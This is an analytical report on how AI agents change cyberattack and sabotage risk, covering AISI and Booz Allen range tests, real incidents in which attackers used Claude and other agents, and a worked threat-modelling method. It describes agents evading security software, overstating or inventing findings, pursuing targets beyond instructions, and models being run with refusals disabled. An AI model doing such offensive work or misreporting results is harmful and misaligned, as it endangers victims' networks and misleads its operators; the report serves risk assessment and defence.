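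The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The figures below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
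| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had been out only since July, and the institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

At the $500,000 salary assumed in Google's survey of attack costs, $168 pays for about forty minutes of an expert's time. That sum is also less than half the average price criminals paid for entry to a network in 2026, so a ransomware gang with a model like this could spend less on the work inside a network than on getting in. But the institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only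 to security users it has approved, and monitors their use of it.

As well as applying known techniques, the agents formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The institute had not seen this in its earlier ranges. An agent that got stuck would write a tool, try it on the network and use the result to decide what to do next, so writing code and operating on the network were not separate stages.

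The institute says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI says a model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

How well hardened Zero Energy was is debatable. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The same model beat Zero Energy in all eleven attempts. Zero Energy lacked all updates from September onwards and one of Windows' built-in protections, which did not work well with the simulation. A network can be much better defended than the institute's earlier ranges without being fully hardened in Irregular's sense.

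### What the ranges leave out

The institute lists most of these gaps itself.

| Range | Where the agent starts | Defenders | If the agent sets off an alert | Physical consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | None | Nothing happens | None |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | None | Nothing happens | Simulated only |
| Zero Energy | Connected, without a login, but with more access than intended | Automatic protection, no security team | Software may block a tool, but nobody responds | None |

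Zero Energy's designers meant agents to take over some outer machines before reaching the protected ones. A mistake in the network's settings let the agents skip that stage, so in effect they started with access inside the network. The next version will test agents that start outside the network separately from those that start inside. Until then, nobody can tell how much the mistake contributed to the perfect scores.

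Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) gives some idea of how much a foothold matters. The consulting firm tested 18 models on an office network, with and without an employee's login. About two-thirds of the models reliably got into the network without a login, but only Claude Mythos could then take control of it. Four models took control at some point in the tests, so the other three apparently needed the login, which an attacker could get by stealing a password. A single test network can't show how many real companies an agent could enter from outside.

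The firm also tested whether models could find flaws in software. Models of all kinds scored close to the maximum on a flaw that the testers had planted in a small program, but only Claude Mythos 5 understood a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library well enough to exploit it. This difference is a good reason to discount success on ranges with a planted route, such as The Last Ones. It is a weaker reason to discount success on Zero Energy, where the agents had to find a route that nobody had prepared.

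The absence of human defenders is harder to dismiss. In the early ranges, an agent could act without avoiding detection and start again if it failed. On a real network, its first failure might lead a security team to lock it out. An agent that learns by trial and error also makes many mistakes, which give defenders more chances to notice it.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents have improved more slowly at hiding than at attacking, as one would expect if they depend on quick feedback. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. On evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. This is only one comparison, and it doesn't show how either model would fare against human defenders. Agents may learn to avoid automatic defences more easily, because they can tell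 when software has blocked their tools. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of test networks, found that some models could alter their tools to get past such protection.

A security team would also have to respond quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours in its median run, whereas the attackers at Change Healthcare spent nine days in the network before they encrypted anything. Defenders who review alerts the next morning might have caught those attackers about a week before the encryption but been too late to stop the agent.

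Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, old equipment or real users. This makes the agent's task easier because there is less to search and no employee who might report something strange, but harder because there are fewer weak points and nobody to trick.

The ranges are also short compared with real campaigns. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) said in March that AI systems able to automate months-long campaigns might seem distant but could arrive within years. In February, the institute estimated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models beat that trend. The longest task in the institute's set takes 12 hours. If the doubling continued from there, models would manage a month of full-time human work after about a year and a half. The institute warns that its trend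 is not a forecast, and real campaigns may involve less work than their length suggests.

Some of the omissions cause the tests to understate what attackers could do with agents. The agents in Zero Energy had no internet access and no human to steer them, and the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". Booz Allen found that a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Claude Mythos once testers connected the Sonnet model to software that gave it tools and memory and helped it recover from mistakes.

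Tests on these ranges do not show how many attacks will follow. In September, before the Zero Energy results, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) now says that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

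### Real industrial equipment in the laboratory

Booz Allen also ran a test with physical equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They did not know the systems beforehand and adapted when something blocked them. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that the models manipulated physical equipment.

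The attackers in Ukraine in 2016 took at least a month to get from the office network to the control network. They took longer partly because they had to stay hidden in a working electricity company, and they may have spent much of the time waiting. Even so, a time of 16 minutes casts doubt on whether crossing from IT to OT needs a specialist.

Making equipment move is only part of industrial sabotage. The agents found the right controls on unfamiliar systems and sent commands that worked, which is more than most intruders on an office network could do. But whoever sets an agent's objective has already decided which effect is worth causing. Saboteurs have to work that out themselves, and this is where knowledge of the physical process matters most. They also need the effect to last, which almost no real attackers have managed.

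Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results because it sells cyber services to the US government. *The Offensive Frontier* also urges the United States to speed up its use of AI agents for both attack and defence. This is no reason to think the firm misreported the test, but an independent laboratory should repeat it before anyone relies on the perfect score.

The other experiment gave a less impressive result. Forescout, a company that sells security for industrial and other connected devices, published it in September 2026. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an attack that worked on one controller to a different model of controller, and they managed to run their own code on the second device (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in tokens, according to ITPro's *Security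 researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

People did a significant share of the work. The researchers had to steer the model away from dead ends, and they permanently disabled the controller when they later tried to extend the attack. The price leaves out their wages and the equipment. Forescout concludes that AI can help with this kind of attack but that it is not easy. The company profits when its customers worry about industrial devices, so its emphasis on the difficulties makes the account more credible.

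Booz Allen's agents may have needed so much less help because the two tests involved different tasks. An agent that operates a plant through its normal controls can send commands the equipment is built to accept. Forescout's researchers were trying to make a controller run code its manufacturer never intended it to run, and such devices give little useful feedback when something goes wrong. The tests may also have used different models and different amounts of supporting software.

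Forescout's result matters for attacks like Triton, in which the attackers would have had to modify their malware for each new site. If adapting an attack to another device takes a few hundred dollars and a day of an expert's time, more of the 18,000 sites with the same safety device become practical targets. The expert still needs the device to practise on, and probably a spare. A mistake on a controller in a working plant could expose the intruders, as it did in Saudi Arabia, although saboteurs who only want to stop a machine might not mind breaking its controller.

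### Which stages get shorter

The evidence is strongest for the work between the first foothold and control of the network. With 100 million tokens, the best model in February averaged about 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. By December two models had beaten a much harder network in every completed run, writing whatever code they needed. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, so a larger budget doesn't explain the improvement. It is no longer safe to assume in a threat model that this work requires an experienced person, at least on a network without an alert security team. Attackers may still have trouble getting a model this capable without its safeguards, but that obstacle depends on what developers release and will disappear once an open-weight model can do the same.

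For ransomware, this affects the stage that seemed to limit the number of attacks. Suppose a gang has five skilled hackers who can each handle two victims a month, so it attacks ten companies a month even though brokers offer it a hundred footholds. With agents that work as reliably as they did in Zero Energy, it could attack all hundred for about $17,000 in tokens, and the next limit would be the supply of footholds. The gang could not expect ten times the income, because tests on simulated networks don't measure whether victims will pay.

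The evidence on whether agents can break into networks is mixed. Most models got a foothold in Booz Allen's office network without a login, which suggests that agents can often enter a network that has an exposed weakness. The institute's ranges don't test entry properly, and none of these tests involved tricking an employee or buying a password. Agents may also increase the supply of footholds, but Zero Energy provides no evidence that they will.

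In industrial attacks, agents could help attackers cross into OT and explore it faster. An agent might have mapped the network of the smaller Polish heat plant in hours, or used the week the attackers spent there to map it more thoroughly than they did. That would ease the trade-off between speed and intensity that Maschmeyer describes, since attackers would learn more in the same time. It would improve control less, because an agent can find every address on the network without being able to determine what happens when a particular drive stops.

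The staff at that plant got the turbine running again from backups. None of these tests included anyone trying to restore the system during the attack, so they don't show whether staff could recover from an agent's attack as they did from the human one, or whether the agent would undo their repairs faster than they could make them.

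## What attackers have been observed doing with language models

Real attackers face security teams and victims who refuse to pay, and the test networks had neither. Since 2025, AI companies and security firms have reported a growing number of cases of attackers using language models.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic found a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked on behalf of the Chinese state, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

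| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Gave the initial instructions |
| Getting in | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved each attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what they opened | Authorised their use |
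| Taking data | Extracted it and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote notes on every stage | Apparently passed access on to other teams |

In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided nothing else limits them. The group was already professional and well funded, so the gain is in how many operations a skilled group can run, and it is little evidence of how much beginners would gain.

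The group mostly used free, publicly available hacking tools, so it was evidently not short of them. Its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. Claude wrote some code to exploit particular flaws, but it mainly did the work of the people who would otherwise have operated the tools.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among the 30 targets. Nobody has published this group's success rate without AI, so the low number doesn't show that Claude did badly. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. They could easily catch a false password by trying it, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes someone who knows the subject.

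Many outsiders doubted Anthropic's account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covers objections to the 90% figure, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some critics called the whole story "made up". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta published open-weight models. Other critics complained that Anthropic had given defenders little they could use.

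As critics have said, nobody outside Anthropic can check the figure of 80 to 90%. Anthropic inferred it from the number and pattern of requests, and it covers only "tactical work", which excludes choosing the targets and building the system that ran Claude. Several security firms have since found AI agents in attacks they investigated themselves. Those cases don't confirm the percentage, but they make the general picture more believable and make the suggestion that Anthropic invented the story look much weaker.

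### Extortion and ransomware

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed a case in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The criminal started with stolen remote access and directed the operation closely. Claude analysed the victims' financial records, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic gave no figures for what victims paid.

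AI has helped attackers break in less than the number of attempts might suggest. An affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang left a server open to the internet, and the security company CloudSEK examined its contents. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that did reconnaissance, built tools and kept notes so that work could resume in a new session. The affiliate chose the targets and approved sensitive steps. Most attempts failed, including a scan of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw that produced no confirmed hits. The agent let the affiliate make many more attempts, but extra attempts help little if they all fail for the same reason. The successes came from leaked passwords and a single unpatched flaw.

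Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that the vulnerabilities found with AI were well understood and of low sophistication. As Smeets argued, known flaws can still be enough for an attacker to get in.

Attackers have also used automation to find more ways into systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group who searched 1.8 million mobile apps for access keys that developers had exposed by mistake. Most of the operator's confirmed breaches began with keys from this search or from a second source of stolen keys. Ordinary software can do such a search, so AI's part was probably to help build and run it.

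AI has contributed more once attackers are inside a victim's systems. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave agents stolen passwords and let them work towards administrative control of victims' networks. *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (Coker, 2026) had earlier reported that what appears to be the same group was using a commercial coding agent for reconnaissance and exploitation. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes attacks in which the 3AM gang split the work between a person at a keyboard and an agent. One attacker linked to ShinyHunters went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected working logins for more than 40 companies in 34 hours, and Anthropic found that agents had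 done nearly all of the work.

These times support the finding from the test networks that agents can replace skilled people at this stage. They can't fairly be compared with the days attackers spent inside Change Healthcare, because stealing data from a cloud service can take much less work than locking a whole company's machines.

Agents also help attackers analyze stolen data. LeMagIT's *Ransomware & IA* (2026) reports that extortionists now use AI to get more value from it. But in the cases Anthropic described in 2026, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

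An agent did more of the work in JadePuffer, the June 2026 attack. Sysdig, the security company that discovered it, called it the first case of "agentic ransomware". The agent entered through a known flaw, stole passwords, spread, encrypted data and delivered the ransom note. When a login failed, the agent identified the cause in 31 seconds. CyberScoop notes that the agent did not complete every step, and IT Pro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* also stresses that a person was still involved.

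The agent also undermined the extortion by never saving the decryption key, so paying could not have brought the data back, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). Victims already doubt that gangs will keep their word, and a few cases like this would give them another reason not to pay. But the mistake is easy to correct, so it is poor evidence of a lasting limit on what agents can do.

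AI has therefore helped criminals break in, work inside networks, analyse stolen data and set a price. The evidence on negotiation is thinner. Axios reports that the JadePuffer attacker automated it, but none of these accounts shows that AI persuades more victims to pay. Anthropic's assessment in 2026 was that AI reduces the cost of an attack but leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged. Lower costs could still make smaller victims worth attacking.

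### Spies, students and a hacktivist

Anthropic claims in a 2026 report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but the report's cases are better evidence that AI lets skilled people do more. One case was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Another involved a Chinese-speaking group that included two computing students, one of whom had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

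The best support for the claim is the case of a French-speaking hacktivist who, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and other bodies, and got into at least 14. The hacktivist also built a search engine for stolen personal data. This work would once have taken a team, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand.

Code mattered in all three operations. The Russian group's agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The intruders at the larger Polish heat plant could have used this capability, because security software blocked both versions of their wiper. The Chinese group's agents searched for flaws in network devices around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The hacktivist used Claude to develop code for a previously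 undocumented flaw. Better code is therefore useful to some attackers, even though many others get in with stolen passwords.

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and citizens' records. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

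The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the data it collected and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude also wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for working inside the network, and revised it whenever something failed. A separate system for controlling the compromised machines went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos judged that AI had cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, although all the methods were already public.

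During this work, Claude came across a server that links the utility's industrial equipment to its office network. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude recognised the server's purpose, judged it a valuable target and studied the manufacturer's documentation. A single password protected the server, so Claude generated a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the operational technology (OT) network.

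People who think code and text are the bottleneck can cite almost everything before the last step of the attack. An attacker with no evident industrial knowledge got a large set of tools and a correct judgement about which server mattered, without an engineer's help. The judgement may have helped more than the tools, because free tools already do much of what the 17,000 lines of code did. Dragos concluded that AI makes industrial systems more visible to intruders who are already in an office network.

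The failure supports the view that access is the bottleneck. Writing more code would not have given the attacker the password, which evidently wasn't in the manufacturer's documentation either. Even with the password, the attacker would still have had to learn how the utility's pumps and drains worked, and then keep them disabled while staff tried to restart them. Dragos also found that current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

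Both readings can be correct because an attack has to succeed at every stage. Suppose 100 intruders a year get into the office networks of water utilities, five of them notice the route to the industrial equipment and try it, and one utility in ten has a password they can guess. On average, one intruder gets through every two years. If AI raises the number who notice and try the route from five to 50, five get through each year, even though the passwords are no weaker. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could increase the danger without helping at the stage that stopped this attacker.

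The outcome also depended on one utility's password. Many of the Polish wind and solar sites still had default passwords, so an attacker using the same methods there would probably have got in. Dragos sells software that monitors industrial networks, so its advice that prevention alone is becoming less effective suits its business. But it does not exaggerate what the AI achieved, which makes the rest of its account more convincing.

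### Scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* that unidentified attackers were looking for Siemens industrial controllers exposed to the internet and using AI to write scripts for attacking them. The agencies said AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to write such scripts.

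The agencies call this an active threat, but they describe damaged equipment, safety incidents and interrupted production only as possible outcomes. The attackers had read data from controllers and written data to them, which the agencies think was mainly reconnaissance and preparation. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* notes that the advisory mentions no high-impact attacks, and that other attacks had targeted OT systems in at least 12 states, with no confirmed disruption of water supplies.

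Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, is more pessimistic. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, quotes him as saying that the barrier "used to be expertise" and is now time. He also thinks the second half of such an operation takes little effort once the first half is done. That seems wrong for precise or lasting damage, since most of the attackers in the industrial cases failed in the second half. It is more plausible for an attacker who only wants to stop a pump for a few hours.

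If a controller's owner has left it open to anyone on the internet, the remaining obstacle may well be knowing how to write a script for it, so making code easier to write could matter a great deal. But some attackers, like the hackers in Aliquippa, don't need a script.

### Which stages people ask for help with

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Many of the people behind these accounts may never have broken into anything, so the study comes closer to a list of would-be attackers, which incident records can't provide.

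| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing tools, mainly malware | 69% |
| Disguising code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from compromised machines | 56% |
| Interfering with security software | 55% |
| Moving from machine to machine in a network | 6.5% |

The study doesn't record where each person's attack failed, so it can't distinguish between two explanations for this pattern. The simplest is that most attackers want code because they are short of it. The other is that nearly everyone asks for tools at the start, but most then fail to get into a network and so never need help moving through one.

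Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. The highest scorers were the most likely to seek help with tasks inside a compromised network, such as collecting passwords or exploring its accounts. The 54 who used Claude to move between machines averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Phishing help was about as common among the lowest scorers as among the highest.

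Part of this result may come from the scoring, which gives more weight to activities inside a network. Guru and colleagues explain that the scores add up the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the possible harm, so a worrying case still scores highly when nobody has found a victim. A high score therefore means that Anthropic's staff should worry about an account, but it isn't a forecast, and the account's owner may have achieved nothing.

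Over the year, requests for help with exploring accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with tool development fell by 12% and with phishing by 8.6%. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from about a third to 56%, although better detection may explain some of that. Attackers seem to be moving from asking for code to having agents carry out the attack, which fits the ransomware cases.

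Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. This could mean that beginners now get as much help as experts, but Claude graded people's skill from their requests, so an expert who gives an agent short, simple instructions may look like a novice.

### What is known about biology

No public source describes a biological attack carried out with the help of a language model. The closest evidence is five cases in Anthropic's 2026 report of scientists using Claude for research that could serve either medicine or weapons. They used it to draft grant applications, plan studies, analyse data and do design work on a computer. Anthropic said it was not asserting that any of them meant harm, and that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats".

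In one case, Anthropic's safeguards had limited a researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mostly clerical help. In another, a stronger model drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

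Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called the cases "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI. Anthropic did not go that far. Its head of threat intelligence said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into weapons.

These people were working scientists, and at least some of them had access to laboratories, so they already had much of what a beginner lacks according to the tacit knowledge argument. The cases show that these experts, like those in most fields, find models useful for research, but not whether a model would help an untrained person build a weapon.

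The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, mainly because such attacks were rare before AI. If serious non-state attempts came to light twice every thirty years on average, the chance of seeing none in four years would be 77% if AI changed nothing and 59% if AI had doubled the rate. Four years without a known attempt would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it had doubled the rate.

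An attempt might also stay hidden for years. Anthropic notes that most researchers in the Soviet programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work, so even someone asking a model for help might not know what the research was for.

### Why company reports are a skewed sample

Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A reader who counted them would greatly overestimate how often attackers use agents for whole operations. The study of 832 accounts is less selective, but it includes only people Anthropic caught whose activities it could describe in enough detail.

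AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate the danger and to play it down. A dramatic case makes a model look powerful and supports calls for regulation that might hurt competitors, as LeCun alleged. But companies also want customers and investors to believe that their safeguards work. Anthropic was planning a share offering when it published the 2026 cases, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, which could reflect good safeguards or a failure to notice some of the misuse.

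Security firms' evidence has a different bias, because they learn most from careless attackers. CloudSEK could describe the Rhysida affiliate's methods because the affiliate had left a server open. Attackers who make such mistakes may also be worse than average at breaking into companies, so these cases could make AI-assisted attacks look less successful than they are.

An AI company can read an attacker's requests but often can't see what happened to the victim. The victim's investigators can't easily tell whether AI was involved, because a login with a stolen password looks much the same in the logs whether a person or an AI agent made it. They can therefore record attacks that used AI as ordinary ones, so nobody can calculate AI's share of all attacks from published incidents. The Monterrey case is unusually informative because investigators recovered the attacker's scripts and could compare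 them with what happened on the utility's network.

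## How to revise a threat model when some stages get cheaper

Published incidents don't reveal how many attacks AI is responsible for, so anyone revising a threat model has to estimate its effect stage by stage. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name the actor, including the skills, money and contacts it already has.
2. List the stages of the attack, from choosing a target to causing the harm.
3. Mark what limits this actor at each stage: code or text, access, tacit knowledge or logistics.
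4. Enter uplift only where evidence shows that a model helps this kind of actor.
5. Recompute the chance of success, the time each attack takes and the number of attempts.
6. Check which stage now holds the actor back.
7. Set a date for the next review.

Most of this is established practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and its likely impact, and then look for bottlenecks that AI could relieve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* starts from an estimate of the risk with little or no AI and adjusts it.

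The rule about evidence keeps speculation out, but evidence arrives late, and AI models may well help at a stage that nobody has tested. It therefore makes sense to keep a second set of figures that includes plausible but unmeasured uplift. If both sets lead to the same decision, there is no need to resolve whether that uplift is real before acting.

A year is probably too long to wait before the next review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that the security landscape changes continuously, which makes it hard to set a threshold for extreme risk. At the rate the AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the tasks models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, which is a better interval for reviews.

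Both examples below use invented figures and the formula expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success. In a real model, the number of attempts would be among the least certain inputs. The nine security experts who made estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* disagreed much more about quantities, such as attempts and damage, than about probabilities.

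### A ransomware affiliate who can buy what is missing

The affiliate rents his ransomware and buys access to networks from brokers. They offer him 20 usable footholds a month, but his two skilled workers can handle only four, so he makes 48 attempts a year. Half succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage.

Suppose a model now writes ransomware for free. The affiliate no longer has to share his ransoms with the developers, but his two-person team still handles four victims a month, so the harm doesn't change.

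Now suppose he gets an agent that writes code and also runs it inside the victim's network. The tests on simulated networks and several recent ransomware cases support including uplift here. He can now use all 20 footholds a month. His success rate falls to 40%, because nobody has shown that agents are good at hiding from a security team. The average damage falls to $600,000, because he picked the richest victims first, so the additional ones are smaller.

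| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 | 0.5 | $1 million | $24 million |
| Free ransomware | 48 | 0.5 | $1 million | $24 million |
| Agents work inside networks | 240 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $57.6 million |
| One very large victim, with or without agents | 1 | 0.02 | $1 billion | $20 million |

The last row covers a yearly foothold in a company whose failure would disrupt a whole industry. The company has a good security team, so the attack has a 2% chance of success. The affiliate would have tried it anyway, with his best people, and agents don't get him a second foothold of this kind. The total expected harm from his attacks rises from $44 million to $77.6 million, but the worst single attack is no more likely than before. An insurer would care a great deal about this increase, while a government planning for the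 loss of a national payment system might see no reason to change its plans.

That result depends on him already trying every very large victim available. If he had been passing up four a year because he lacked staff, he would now try five, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would rise from 2% to nearly 10%. That chance would also rise if agents became good at avoiding security teams.

The supply of footholds now limits how many attacks he can carry out. Halving it from 240 a year to 120 would halve his attacks. Before he had agents, the same cut would have made no difference, because he used only 48 a year.

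### A state team that does not know the plant

The second actor is a government team that wants to shut down a power plant for several days. It has money and programmers but nobody who knows how this plant works.

| Stage | What limits the team | Chance before | Chance with shown uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the office network | Very little | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Crossing into OT | Skilled labour | 0.5 | 0.8 |
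| Learning how the plant works | Access to its files and engineers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Building and testing tools | Equipment to test on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Making the effect last | Staff who restore the plant | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All stages | | 1% | 1.6% |

Only the value for crossing into OT changes. The new value, 0.8, is based on Booz Allen's laboratory test, which had no human defenders, so it may be too high.

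Each operation used to take six months, including one month for the crossing. If an agent cuts that month to about a day, the team can attempt 2.4 operations a year instead of two. If each success causes $500 million of harm, expected harm rises from $10 million to $19.2 million a year. The chance of at least one success in a year rises from 2% to just under 4%. Unlike the affiliate's worst attack, this one has become more likely, because the agent helps with a stage that the severe attack requires.

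Learning how the plant works is still the weakest stage. If using a model to read stolen documents raised the chance of success at this stage from 0.1 to 0.2, expected harm would double again. No published test has measured this effect, so it belongs in the second set of figures. Recruiting an engineer who used to work at the plant might raise the chance to 0.5, which would help the team more than all the AI assistance in this example.

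The team might also change its goal and use agents to attack hundreds of small, badly protected energy sites. The formula handles this poorly because it adds up the harm from each site as if the sites were independent. A grid can cope with losing a few small sites, but losing several hundred at once might endanger it. A simultaneous attack on many sites therefore needs its own row, with its own estimate of harm.

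### Stating the uncertainty in biology

A similar table for biological weapons would look much more precise than the evidence allows, because the number of attempts and their chances of success are largely unknown. Researchers disagree about whether to put numbers on such risks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) prefer verbal thresholds even for cyberattacks, because tying test results to a numerical threshold "would suggest a level of calculability and rigour" that nobody can yet achieve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues instead that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

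For biology, a reasonable compromise is to give a wide range and explain where it comes from. The estimate should state which group, harm and period it covers, whether it is based on measurements or opinions, and what evidence would change it.

Suppose specialists put the yearly chance of some defined attack, without AI, between 0.01% and 0.1%. The largest laboratory trial found that a language model multiplied novices' success on a typical task by somewhere between 0.74 and 2.6. Nobody knows whether that ratio holds for a real attack, but if it did, the chance with AI would lie between about 0.007% and 0.26%. The top of this range is 35 times the bottom. Most of that spread, a factor of ten, comes from uncertainty about the original risk. Another trial would narrow only the remaining factor of 3.5, which comes from uncertainty about the effect of AI.

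Where nobody has measured uplift, the threat model should list it as unknown, not zero. Averaging experts' estimates can also mislead. An expert who thinks tacit knowledge is a strong barrier would recommend different policies from one who thinks it is mostly a myth, and the average of their estimates might match neither expert's view.

### Two opposite mistakes

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag hacking test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). How much this changes the risk of attack depends on which stage the improvement affects and for whom. The affiliate already had more footholds than he could use, so a model that was better at finding ways in would not have increased his attacks. For a gang with no way in, the same improvement could raise the risk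 far more than threefold.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also argues that safety policies based on scores never estimate the risk itself, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

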